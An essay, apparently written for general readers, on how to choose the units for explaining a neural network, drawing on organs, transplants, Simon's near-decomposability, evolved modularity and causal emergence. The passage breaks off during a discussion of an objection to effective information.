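# Choosing the level of description at which to understand a complex system, from the organs of a body to the parts of a neural network

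## Levels of description and the parts of a neural network

A level of description is a choice of which things to treat as a system's parts and which of their properties to describe. Physicists usually describe gas in a bottle by its temperature, pressure and density, though in principle they could write one equation for each particle. Marr (1982), a vision neuroscientist, used this example to argue that one can almost never understand a complex system by simply extrapolating from the properties of its smallest components. He thought scientists need several descriptions and need to show that these agree with one another, even where it is impractical to spell out the links in full.

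An anatomist can divide a human body into limbs, organs, cells or atoms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training rather than written by a programmer. It also has several possible kinds of parts, which could be its layers, its neurons, patterns in the numbers it computes, or single numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network produces its outputs, and they have not settled which of these parts to use.

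Thomas Dooms's undated post *Neural networks and the human body* compares the parts of a network with the organs of a body. He argues that medicine had an advantage because organs seem "neatly separated by membranes". Even inside an organ there is clear structure, as in the lungs, where a tree of tubes guides air to small sacs. Neural networks seem to him to lack such natural divisions. Engineers design them layer by layer, but the layers do not look interpretable. Some neurons respond to recognisable things such as cars or dogs, while others respond to unrelated things, such as leaves and dice, or to nothing coherent at all. Dooms says he knows nothing about medicine, and he gives no measurements of how separate organs are or how structured networks are, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

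In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the unit of analysis, the kind of part an explanation is built from, as a hypothesis to be tested. They cite evidence for using groups of cells in one case and single units in another. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read off an animal's task from the joint activity of many cells after leaving out every cell that was individually selective, so a study of single cells would have missed this information. In artificial networks, however, other experimenters found single units with a clear meaning and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

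Researchers in this field have often compared their work to biology. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) likened the close study of neurons and weights to the arrival of the microscope, which gave biologists new objects to study as well as a sharper view of old ones. They modelled their three claims about neural networks on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's last claim, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong, and they acknowledged that their own claims were speculative. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) compared such work to tracing tiny veins and noted that anatomists talk mostly about organs and organ systems. They asked whether a network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system, and found some larger groupings in networks that classify images.

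More recent writers tend to compare networks with the brain instead. That comparison is less promising because neuroscientists have changed their minds more than once about what the brain's units are. Hu and colleagues describe a shift from single selective cells to populations of cells, and then to how a population's activity changes over time.

### Three senses of "level"

People who argue about the right level of description often mean different things by "level". Three meanings matter for neural networks, and a pocket calculator illustrates all of them.

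A list such as atom, cell, organ orders levels by size. For the calculator, the list would run from silicon atoms through transistors and the chip to the whole device. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, distinguishes size from composition. A cell is part of an organ, whereas a louse is far smaller than the whale it clings to but is not part of it. The two orderings usually agree, since no part is larger than its whole, and someone choosing units for a body or a network nearly always has composition in mind. Craver argues that a cell is at a lower level than the organ that contains it, but that it means very little to say two unrelated things are "at the same level". On this view, no single cellular level runs through all of nature, and the unit that suits one organ, or one behaviour of a network, may not suit the next.

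Marr's levels of analysis are three questions about anything that processes information: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what hardware. Marr illustrated them with a cash register. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a calculator that works out 89 + 12 = 101. At the computational level, the calculator adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents the numbers in some notation and follows steps suited to that notation. In decimal, the first step is to add 9 and 2, write 1 and carry 1; in binary, the sum becomes 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. At the implementation level, electronic circuits carry out the steps, although cogs could do so too.

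The "why" in the computational question is easy to forget. Marr derived addition from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, which explains why a cash register adds rather than multiplies.

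All three of Marr's questions concern the whole calculator. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) therefore distinguishes his levels from levels of organisation, where a whole stands above its parts. Some psychologists argue that people could work out the procedure of a calculator with unknown symbols much more easily once they realised that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how anyone would realise this. Marr's answer was to look for cues in the system's environment, but they think he overestimated how obvious such cues are. Marr's working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), written six years before his book, listed four "levels of description" rather than three, one of them for an algorithm already tied to particular mechanisms. There the phrase covers only kinds of question about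 a computation, a narrower meaning than in the example of gas in a bottle.

The remaining sense of "level" is degree of abstraction, or how much detail a description leaves out. An engineer can record the voltage across one of the calculator's transistors at every instant, or only whether the transistor is on or off. Both records describe the hardware at the same scale, but the second leaves out more detail.

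Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, call the three senses orthogonal, meaning that a choice in one leaves the others open. For example, one can ask what is computed, and why, by a part of the calculator as small as the few transistors that add two binary digits. One can also give a hardware account of the whole calculator, covering its battery drain and the heat it gives off. But writers often confuse the senses. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), a paper on theories of language processing, introduces Marr's levels as a way to view one object at "different degrees of abstraction", and Marr encouraged this reading when he called the computational level the most abstract. If someone asks which parts of a network to study, telling them to study its algorithm doesn't answer the question, because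 one can state the same algorithm in terms of layers, neurons, or something else.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. Given some text, such a model scores every possible next piece of text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because anyone can download it and researchers have studied it heavily.

The process starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. One table in the model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers, and a second table assigns a vector to the token's position in the text. The sum of the two vectors is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is the vector to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read.

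GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each works in two steps. In the first step, attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of information drawn from them, and adds the result to the stream. A head might, for example, give most of its weight at the word "she" to a woman's name earlier in the sentence. In the second step neurons operate on each position separately. If *x* is the vector in the stream when a layer begins, the two steps are

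x′ = x + (sum of the heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ, where aᵢ = g(vᵢ · x′ + bᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the list of 768 weights through which neuron *i* reads the stream, and vᵢ · x′ is the sum obtained by multiplying each entry of vᵢ by the matching entry of x′ and adding the products. The constant bᵢ shifts that sum, and the function *g* leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. The result, aᵢ, measures how strongly the neuron responds. The neuron then adds the fixed vector wᵢ, multiplied by aᵢ, to the stream. The formulas omit a rescaling before each step and a few constants. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with the vector of every token in its vocabulary to produce the scores.

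Weights and activations are easy to confuse. Training fixes the weights, including every vᵢ and wᵢ, and they stay the same whatever the input. Activations, such as aᵢ or the contents of the stream, are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Weights are closer to anatomy and activations to physiology.

The units of GPT-2 small cover a wide range of sizes:

| Unit | Number in the model | Weights in each |
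|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | about 7.1 million |
| Attention head | 144 (12 per layer) | about 197,000 |
| Neuron | 36,864 (3,072 per layer) | about 1,500 |
| Single weight | about 124 million | 1 |

About 39 million of the weights are outside the layers, in the tables for tokens and positions. GPT-2 small has roughly ten million times as many weights as layers, and it is tiny by present standards.

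Because each layer only adds to the stream, its output remains available to every later layer, not just the next one. Voss and colleagues made this point about image networks with the same additive design, in which one can, to some extent, redraw the usual sequence of blocks as parallel branches. A layer boundary therefore does not seal off its contents as Dooms imagines a membrane does.

A direction is another kind of unit, which the table leaves out because a network has no fixed number of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations on some input are 3 and 1. The pair (3, 1) is a point on a plane, and we can measure how far it lies along any direction in that plane. Its distance along (1, 0) is 3, the activation of the first neuron. Its distance along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which combines the activations of both neurons. The residual stream of GPT-2 small works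 the same way with 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, but there are infinitely many directions, and researchers have to find the ones that matter. When a direction stands for some property of the input or output, they call it a feature. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, like a plane within a room, and it suits properties that take more than one number to describe, such as a position on a map.

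Olah and colleagues took features in this sense to be the fundamental unit of networks, partly because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A direction may involve one neuron or all 3,072 in a layer, so it isn't usefully described as larger or smaller than a neuron, and features don't belong between neurons and weights on a scale of size. Vilas and colleagues describe the move from neurons to directions as a change in the level of abstraction, which seems a better description.

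### Ablation and patching

Whichever unit researchers choose, they need to know whether the network relies on it. Activations alone can't show this. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties that their training task never required, so a property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting its output. To test whether the network relies on a property, researchers usually interfere with the network and see what changes.

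In ablation, a researcher removes a unit or replaces its activation with an uninformative one, such as zero or the unit's average over many texts, and then measures how the output changes. Ablation is similar to making a lesion in an animal, except that the researcher can undo it at once and repeat it on any input.

Patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on another input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Italy is" but replaces one attention head's output with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises, that head's output carries something that distinguishes the two countries. Patching tests for a narrower effect than ablation, because it leaves whatever the two sentences have in common unchanged. Hu and colleagues point out that the results can depend on how the researcher alters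 the input and measures the effect.

An effect under either technique shows that a unit matters, but not what it does. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a neuron with a causal effect on some behaviour but never specify the operation it performs. They point to work on how GPT models recall facts, where finding the part that carries a fact did not mean that researchers could edit the fact by intervening on that part.

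The size of an effect can also understate or overstate a part's importance. After researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input, so the measured effect may understate what the head normally contributes. Hu and colleagues describe the opposite case in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted a bird's song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had upset circuits further along, which made the region look more necessary than it was.

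Removing units together, as well as one at a time, helps to reveal such backup. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have established this.

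## Why organs are good units for understanding a body

A healthy person can donate a kidney and live normally, because the remaining one grows and makes up most of the lost filtering. Someone who loses both usually dies within weeks without treatment. Removing one kidney therefore reveals little about what the two do together, as with the mice that could hold a plan in either half of the brain. Physicians still understand kidneys well and can explain much of what a kidney does without mentioning its cells.

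### Transplants, dialysis and the heart-lung machine

The kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid from the blood each day and return all but a litre or two. This removes urea, a waste product of protein, and keeps the water, salt and potassium in the blood within narrow limits. Each kidney contains about a million microscopic filtering tubes called nephrons, yet blood normally enters it through one main artery and leaves through one main vein, and urine leaves through one duct, the ureter.

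Transplant surgeons rely on the kidney having so few connections to the rest of the body. They usually leave the failed kidneys in place and put the donated one low in the pelvis, where they join its artery and vein to large vessels nearby and its ureter to the bladder. They don't reconnect its nerves. The new kidney often starts to produce urine before the operation is over, which it could hardly do if its work depended on thousands of particular links with the tissue around it. The patient's immune system recognizes the kidney as foreign by the proteins on the surface of its cells, so the patient has to take drugs to restrain the immune attack. Those proteins are therefore part of the kidney's interface with the body too, along with its blood vessels and ureter.

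A dialysis machine can take over from the kidneys even though it has no nephrons. It pumps blood along one side of a thin membrane and a salt solution along the other, and urea, potassium and excess water pass across. People can live for years this way, so "a filter that regulates the blood" is a good description of a kidney. But many patients become anaemic, because healthy kidneys also release erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. The machine releases none, so doctors have to inject it. Replacing an organ with a device therefore tests how well we have described the organ, since whatever the patient still lacks is something our description left out.

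The heart's function is just as easy to state. It pumps blood around the body in a circuit, as William Harvey argued in 1628, two centuries before Schwann wrote about cells. During heart surgery, a heart-lung machine can do this while the heart is stopped. It drains blood from the large veins, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and returns the blood to the aorta, the body's main artery. The machine replaces the lungs as well as the heart partly because this makes the connections simpler. A machine that replaced only the heart would have to collect and return blood twice, once on its way to the lungs and once on its way to the rest of the body. The easiest unit to replace is therefore not always a single organ.

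Some patients with failing hearts have an implanted pump that pushes blood steadily, and they may have no pulse that a doctor can feel. A heart pumps by beating, but the body seems largely able to do without the beating.

Surgeons can also apply what they learn from one body to the next, because people are so alike inside. A donor's heart, for example, has the same chambers and large vessels as the recipient's.

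### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a general reason why complex systems so often consist of parts within parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

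Suppose the phone rings with probability 0.01 while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps without a call, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but each takes only ten steps and succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch.

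That figure is about twice too high. Simon counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts, roughly what an interruption costs him, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten. The exact expected number of steps needed to complete *n* in a row is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly, or 1,170 in all, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. This ratio depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, Tempus takes about 1.5 times as long.

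Simon applied the same reasoning to evolution, where there is no watchmaker. Parts come together by chance and drift apart again unless they happen to form something stable, so complex things appear much sooner where there are stable intermediate forms. He warned against taking the numbers seriously. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, doubts that reasoning about manufacture carries over to evolution, because natural selection does not assemble finished components as an engineer does. The parable does suit some cases, such as mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. But organs never lived on their own before becoming parts of animals, so the parable explains them poorly.

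### Near-decomposability

Simon's other idea has held up better, and it doesn't depend on how a system arose. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example was a well-insulated building. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to match one another, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

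A small example shows where the two time scales come from. Two rooms, A and B, have two cubicles each. Heat flows between any two cubicles at a rate equal to their temperature difference times a coupling, which is 1 within a room and 0.01 between rooms.

Let D be the difference between the two cubicles in room A. The warmer one loses heat to the cooler one at rate D and the cooler one gains it at the same rate, so the difference shrinks at rate 2D. Each of the two also exchanges heat with both cubicles in B, which adds 2 × 0.01 × D. The total is 2.02D. Now let G be the difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms. Every cubicle in A exchanges heat with two cubicles in B, so A's average falls at rate 0.02G while B's rises at rate 0.02G, and the difference shrinks at 0.04G. Differences within a room therefore fade about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms:

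| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 13.9 |

From time 2 onwards, someone who knows only the average of each room can predict almost everything that happens. Simon stated the general pattern, which is that each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time depends on them only through aggregates such as an average. If we raise the coupling between rooms from 0.01 to 1, both rates become 4, and dividing the cubicles into rooms no longer simplifies anything.

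This explains why a boundary is useful even when it leaks. It also explains why membranes are not really what makes organs good units, although *Neural networks and the human body* credits them. Simon proposed identifying the parts of a society by who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom. The two criteria agree in most physical and biological systems because strong interactions are usually short-range. He named nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions.

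Simon also asked, but did not settle, whether the world really consists largely of nearly decomposable systems or whether we mainly notice those because we cannot follow the others. For organs, transplants count against the second explanation, because a kidney would not work in someone else if it were only a convenient way of dividing up the body.

### Why evolution might produce modules

Biologists call a group of parts a module if they interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. In *The road to modularity*, Wagner, Pavlicev and Cheverud (2007) described growing agreement that organisms are modular but considered the origin of the modules an open problem. Modules make later adaptation easier, since a mutation in one is less likely to damage the others. But this benefit comes only in the long run, and natural selection favours whatever helps an organism reproduce now.

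Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules arise when an organism's problems keep changing but share subproblems. They tested this with simulated evolution, in which a program copies the best networks with random changes over many generations. In one task, a network saw eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between this and reporting whether a pattern appeared on at least one side. Networks evolved under the switching goals became modular and adapted faster than the tangled networks evolved under a fixed goal.

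Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, pointed out that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough to produce modularity, though bacteria from more changeable environments do have more modular metabolisms. They tested a simpler explanation, that connections take a lot of resources to build and maintain. They used the same eight-pixel task with a fixed goal. In 50 runs they selected networks only for correct answers. In another 50 they also selected for a low sum of squared connection lengths, although this counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 25,000 generations.

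Networks evolved with a penalty on connections had a median score of 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for those evolved without it. The penalty also raised median performance from 98 to 100 per cent. When Clune and colleagues changed the task from "both sides" to "either side", networks that had solved the original task with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, while those that had solved it without the penalty took 65. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Scrambling the positions of the pixels did too, which shows that the modules did not simply reflect the layout of the inputs.

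Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found both modular and tangled networks that performed perfectly, so selection for correct answers alone did not favour the modular ones. Even with the cost, the left and right pixels fell into separate modules in only 56 per cent of runs (and in none without it). The cost also increased modularity on a task that could not be split, checking whether any four of the eight pixels were on, so a cluster of connections need not match a subtask.

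Organs contain smaller modules, such as the nephrons in a kidney, and the same pressure may help explain this nesting. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that simulated networks evolved modules within modules when selection favored fewer connections. Without that pressure, they did not, even when the task itself was hierarchical.

These results are only indirect evidence about organs such as the kidney. In the eight-pixel task, the networks of Clune and colleagues had at most 14 units between the pixels and the output, and the best evidence that real organisms economise on connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems. Changing goals also don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks that did not become more modular under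 any settings tried, even though their targets alternated, as a host's might when its parasites evolve. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) argues that modules can also arise without changing goals, because the same genes have to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of a body.

Ordinary training of a language model lacks most of these pressures. The goal, predicting the next token, stays the same throughout. All the weights are there from the start, and the computer does the same arithmetic whether a weight is large or almost zero. Engineers often penalise large weights, but this is not a fixed penalty for each connection, and weights have no length to keep short. Interruptions like Hora's telephone calls don't undo training either, because engineers can save a half-trained network and continue later.

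But training text contains many tasks, from translation to arithmetic. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) cites experiments in which training on several tasks promoted modules, both in image classifiers and in networks that process sequences step by step. A language model is trained on its tasks mixed together rather than in turn, which is closer to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation than to Kashtan and Alon's. Biology therefore gives only weak grounds to expect organs in a trained network, so researchers have to check whether they exist.

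### Where organs are poor units

Hormones connect organs that don't touch. Insulin from the pancreas travels in the blood throughout the body, making muscle and fat take up glucose and the liver release less of it. Simon thought economies were nearly decomposable, except that household consumption interacts strongly with almost every industry. Blood has a similar role in the body, as does the residual stream in a transformer. Physiologists can still treat organs separately because a fairly short list of quantities, such as the levels of glucose, oxygen and particular hormones, captures most of what one organ does to another through the blood. It is harder to treat parts separately when they share a channel and nobody knows which quantities to list.

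We can state the immune system's function, which is to protect the body from infection, but we can't draw a physical boundary around it. Its cells form in the bone marrow, some mature in the thymus, and they gather in the lymph nodes and spleen and move through nearly every tissue.

Some organs do several unrelated jobs. Most of the pancreas makes digestive juices, while small clusters of cells scattered through it, called islets, make insulin and other hormones. Removing the whole organ causes both poor digestion and diabetes, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the two functions depend on each other. The islets are a better unit than the whole pancreas for explaining insulin production. Doctors have transplanted islets on their own, usually into the liver, and some patients could then stop injecting insulin.

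Chirimuuta thinks we should expect such untidiness. Evolution often puts an existing part to a new use, so a part may serve several functions at once, with influences running between levels as well as within them. She cites research on chemical signals inside cells, where everything seems to interact with everything else, and warns that wiring diagrams make these signals look more fixed than they are. She also notes that "organism" comes from the Greek word for a tool. Toolmakers keep parts separate so that they can understand and repair them, and we may be too ready to assume that the parts of bodies are just as separate. Her examples come mainly from brains and cells, though, and the case for treating a heart as a unit is much stronger than the case for a patch of cortex.

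Other traits and diseases don't originate in a single organ. Doctors find no single organ responsible for most cases of high blood pressure, since the kidneys, arteries, nerves and hormones all influence it. Height is a more extreme case. Geneticists have linked about 12,000 DNA variants to adult height, nearly all with tiny effects. Some variants act on the growing ends of bones, but no organ or short list of genes explains why one person is taller than another.

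### A heart disease that starts in the liver

Even where organs are good units, doctors also use other levels of description. People with familial hypercholesterolaemia have very high cholesterol from birth, and those who inherit it from both parents can have heart attacks in childhood. At the level of organs, the explanation is that fatty deposits narrow the arteries that feed the heart until too little blood gets through. A surgeon can route blood around a blockage without knowing why the deposits formed, but more deposits will form.

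Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein found the reason in the 1970s by growing skin cells from patients and from healthy people and adding LDL, the particles that carry most of the cholesterol in blood. Healthy cells took up the particles and made less cholesterol of their own. Cells from severely affected patients kept making it because a faulty gene left them without a working receptor, the protein that catches LDL at the cell's surface.

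This discovery led back to an organ, the liver, which removes most of the LDL from the blood. A disease that kills through the heart therefore begins largely in the liver. In 1984 surgeons in Pittsburgh gave a six-year-old girl with the severe form a new heart and a new liver, and her LDL fell by about four-fifths. Statins act at the level of molecules, by blocking an enzyme that cells use to make cholesterol. Liver cells respond by producing more receptors. This helps patients with one good copy of the gene much more than those with none, which nobody could have predicted from the anatomy of the heart.

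### Questions to ask of a network

Hearts and kidneys suggest some questions about any proposed unit of a neural network:

- Do its elements affect one another much more strongly than they affect the rest of the network?
- Can we list everything that goes in and comes out, and is the list short?
- Can we state what it does without describing its insides, and does that statement predict what happens on new inputs?
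- If we replace it with something else that fits the statement, does the network behave as before, even on tasks we weren't thinking of?
- Do other networks trained in a similar way have the same unit?

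## Whether the question or the system decides the level

Two people can divide the same kidney into different parts and both be right. A transplant surgeon treats it as one object with an artery, a vein and a ureter. A pharmacologist who wants to lower blood pressure thinks about the proteins that carry salt from the nephrons back into the blood. Each would find the other's list of parts of little use. But they can't divide the kidney however they like, because most ways of cutting it up produce pieces that have no function.

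Some researchers think a neural network has one correct set of parts, which they hope to discover. Others think the right parts depend on what one wants to explain or change.

### One true decomposition

Writers on interpretability often assume that a neural network has a correct set of parts to discover. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". The phrase goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to butchering an animal along its joints. In a review of the field, Bereska and Gavves (2024) write of a network's "true, disentangled features" and "ground truth" features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) quotes both works and questions their assumption that a network has a unique natural decomposition, whatever one is trying to explain.

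This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. One popular method of extracting features produces a longer or shorter list depending on a setting the experimenter chooses, and a single feature on the short list can split into several on the long one. Anyone who expects one true list will see this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues suggest that it may be no more of a problem than biologists' ability to study ecosystems, organisms, organs or molecules.

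Joints still matter, because some ways of dividing a system don't help explain it. Craver points out that one could divide a dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of equal length. These parts are useless for understanding how a dog works. Biologists look for parts that are largely separate in Simon's sense and that contribute to something the dog does.

Craver's account combines the two views. He starts from something an animal does, such as learning its way around a maze. Part of the explanation is that the hippocampus, a region of the brain, forms a map of the maze. It does so partly by strengthening connections between cells, and a connection strengthens partly because a particular receptor on the cell's surface opens. Each step can in turn be explained by a smaller mechanism within it. The researcher chooses which behaviour to explain, but whether a given cell contributes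 to it is a fact about the animal. The same cell may contribute to one thing the hippocampus does and not to another.

Williams and colleagues argue that no level of description of a neural network has a special claim to be the mechanistic one, and that the decomposition that helps control a model's outputs may differ from the one that helps detect deception. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Philosophers call this position explanatory pluralism, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some interpretability researchers already seem to hold it.

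A pluralist can still reject a decomposition because it predicts badly. Pluralists and those who believe in one true decomposition disagree about cases where two decompositions both predict well. Suppose two teams divide a network differently but predict the effects of interventions on one behaviour equally accurately. Someone who believes in one true decomposition should expect further tests to favour one team's decomposition or to reveal a third that underlies both, while a pluralist need not expect either. Nobody has yet explained a large model well enough to run this comparison.

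### Causes that fit their effects

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an example of an explanation at the wrong level. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could describe the peg and the board as arrangements of atoms, calculate every path the peg could take, and find that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a terrible one. The useful explanation is that both objects are rigid and that the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner across a face. This explanation works for both wooden and steel pegs, whose atoms have little in common.

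Elliott Sober, another philosopher, replied to Putnam in 1999 that the calculation from atoms does explain why this square peg doesn't fit the round hole. Putnam preferred the geometrical explanation because it covers more cases, but others may have good reasons to want the details. If the peg softened on a hot day and squeezed through, we would need to know about its atoms to explain why.

Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper *Mental Causation* offers a more exact test. A pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect when it was enough to produce the effect and nothing more general would have been enough, so the proportional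 cause here is that the triangle was red.

We can apply the same test to a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One explanation is that the residual stream contained exactly these 768 numbers, but slightly different numbers would also have produced "Paris". Another is that the stream contained information about a European country, but information about Italy would have produced "Rome". If a direction in the stream marks France, the activation along that direction would be a proportional cause.

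The test gives no answer until we specify the effect. Suppose the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson. To explain why she pecked so hard, we have to mention scarlet after all. But once we specify the effect, the answer depends on the pigeon, not on our interests.

A unit can also be too coarse for its effect to be well defined. Total cholesterol, for example, combines the cholesterol in LDL particles, which are harmful, with the cholesterol in HDL particles, which people with less heart disease tend to have more of. The effect of raising total cholesterol by a tenth depends on which particles carry the increase. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who study causal inference, call such an intervention ambiguous. A researcher who steers a model by adding to the activations of a large group of neurons faces the same problem if the neurons have opposing effects.

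### Causal emergence

To use Yablo's test, a person has to name the effect, but Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that one could calculate the best level from the system alone. They were responding partly to the exclusion argument in philosophy, which Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) summarises. According to this argument, if causes at the smallest scale already produce everything that happens, causes at a larger scale would be redundant, so all causal power must belong to the smallest scale.

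Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causal power by a quantity called effective information. To calculate it, an experimenter puts the system into each of its *n* possible states equally often and notes the probability of each next state. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that state *i* leads to state *j*, and let qⱼ be the average of that probability over all the starting states. Then

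EI = (1/n) × the sum, over all *i* and *j*, of pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

Effective information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Effective information is high when the next state reveals a lot about which state the experimenter chose. As *A Primer on Causal Emergence* explains, it is low when states only weakly determine what follows, or when many states lead to the same outcome.

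Take a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to one of those three with equal probability, and from D it stays in D. If all four starting states are equally likely, each next state has probability 1/4. Knowing that the system starts in A, or in B, or in C, gives log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) = 0.415 bits of information about the next state. Knowing that it starts in D gives log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits. The average over the four starting states is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

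If we merge A, B and C into one state, M, the system has two states, M and D, and always stays in the one it starts in. The experimenter tries each equally often, so each next state has an average probability of 1/2, and each start gives log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit. The effective information has risen from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, although the description is less detailed. Hoel calls such a rise causal emergence, and he takes the scale with the highest effective information as the one that best captures the system's causes.

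The gain comes from discarding distinctions that don't affect what happens next. Hoel writes effective information as log₂ *n* times a factor called effectiveness. Effectiveness is determinism, which is high when each state has a predictable successor, minus degeneracy, which is high when many states have the same successor. In our example, merging reduces log₂ *n* from 2 to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. The gain grows with the number of states that move at random among themselves. With seven such states and one that stays put, the detailed description has about 0.54 bits, and with a million it has almost none, while the two-state description still has 1 bit.

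Causal emergence doesn't require randomness. Hoel also describes a deterministic system of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs are on. Many combinations of gate states lead to the same next combination, and grouping them raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. This case is more relevant to neural networks, since a trained network's activations follow exactly from its input and weights. Any causal emergence in such a network would have to come from different activations that lead to the same result.

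In practice, nobody could apply the full search to a language model. There are 15 ways to group four states and 4,140 ways to group eight, and just ten neurons that are either on or off have 1,024 states. If the theory were right, the correct level would still exist even if nobody could find it.

### Objections and revisions

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that the gain is an artefact of the weights. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects that the two calculations use incompatible sets of interventions. Trying A, B, C and D equally often means starting in M three times out of four. But the calculation for the merged system starts in M only half the time. If we keep the weights consistent, the merged description has

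(3/4) log₂(4/3) + (1/4) log₂ 4 = 0.81 bits

The detailed description has the same amount. If we instead start the detailed system in D half the time and in each of the other states one time in six, both descriptions have 1 bit. With consistent weights, a coarse description can never have more bits than a detailed one, because the detailed state determines the coarse one.

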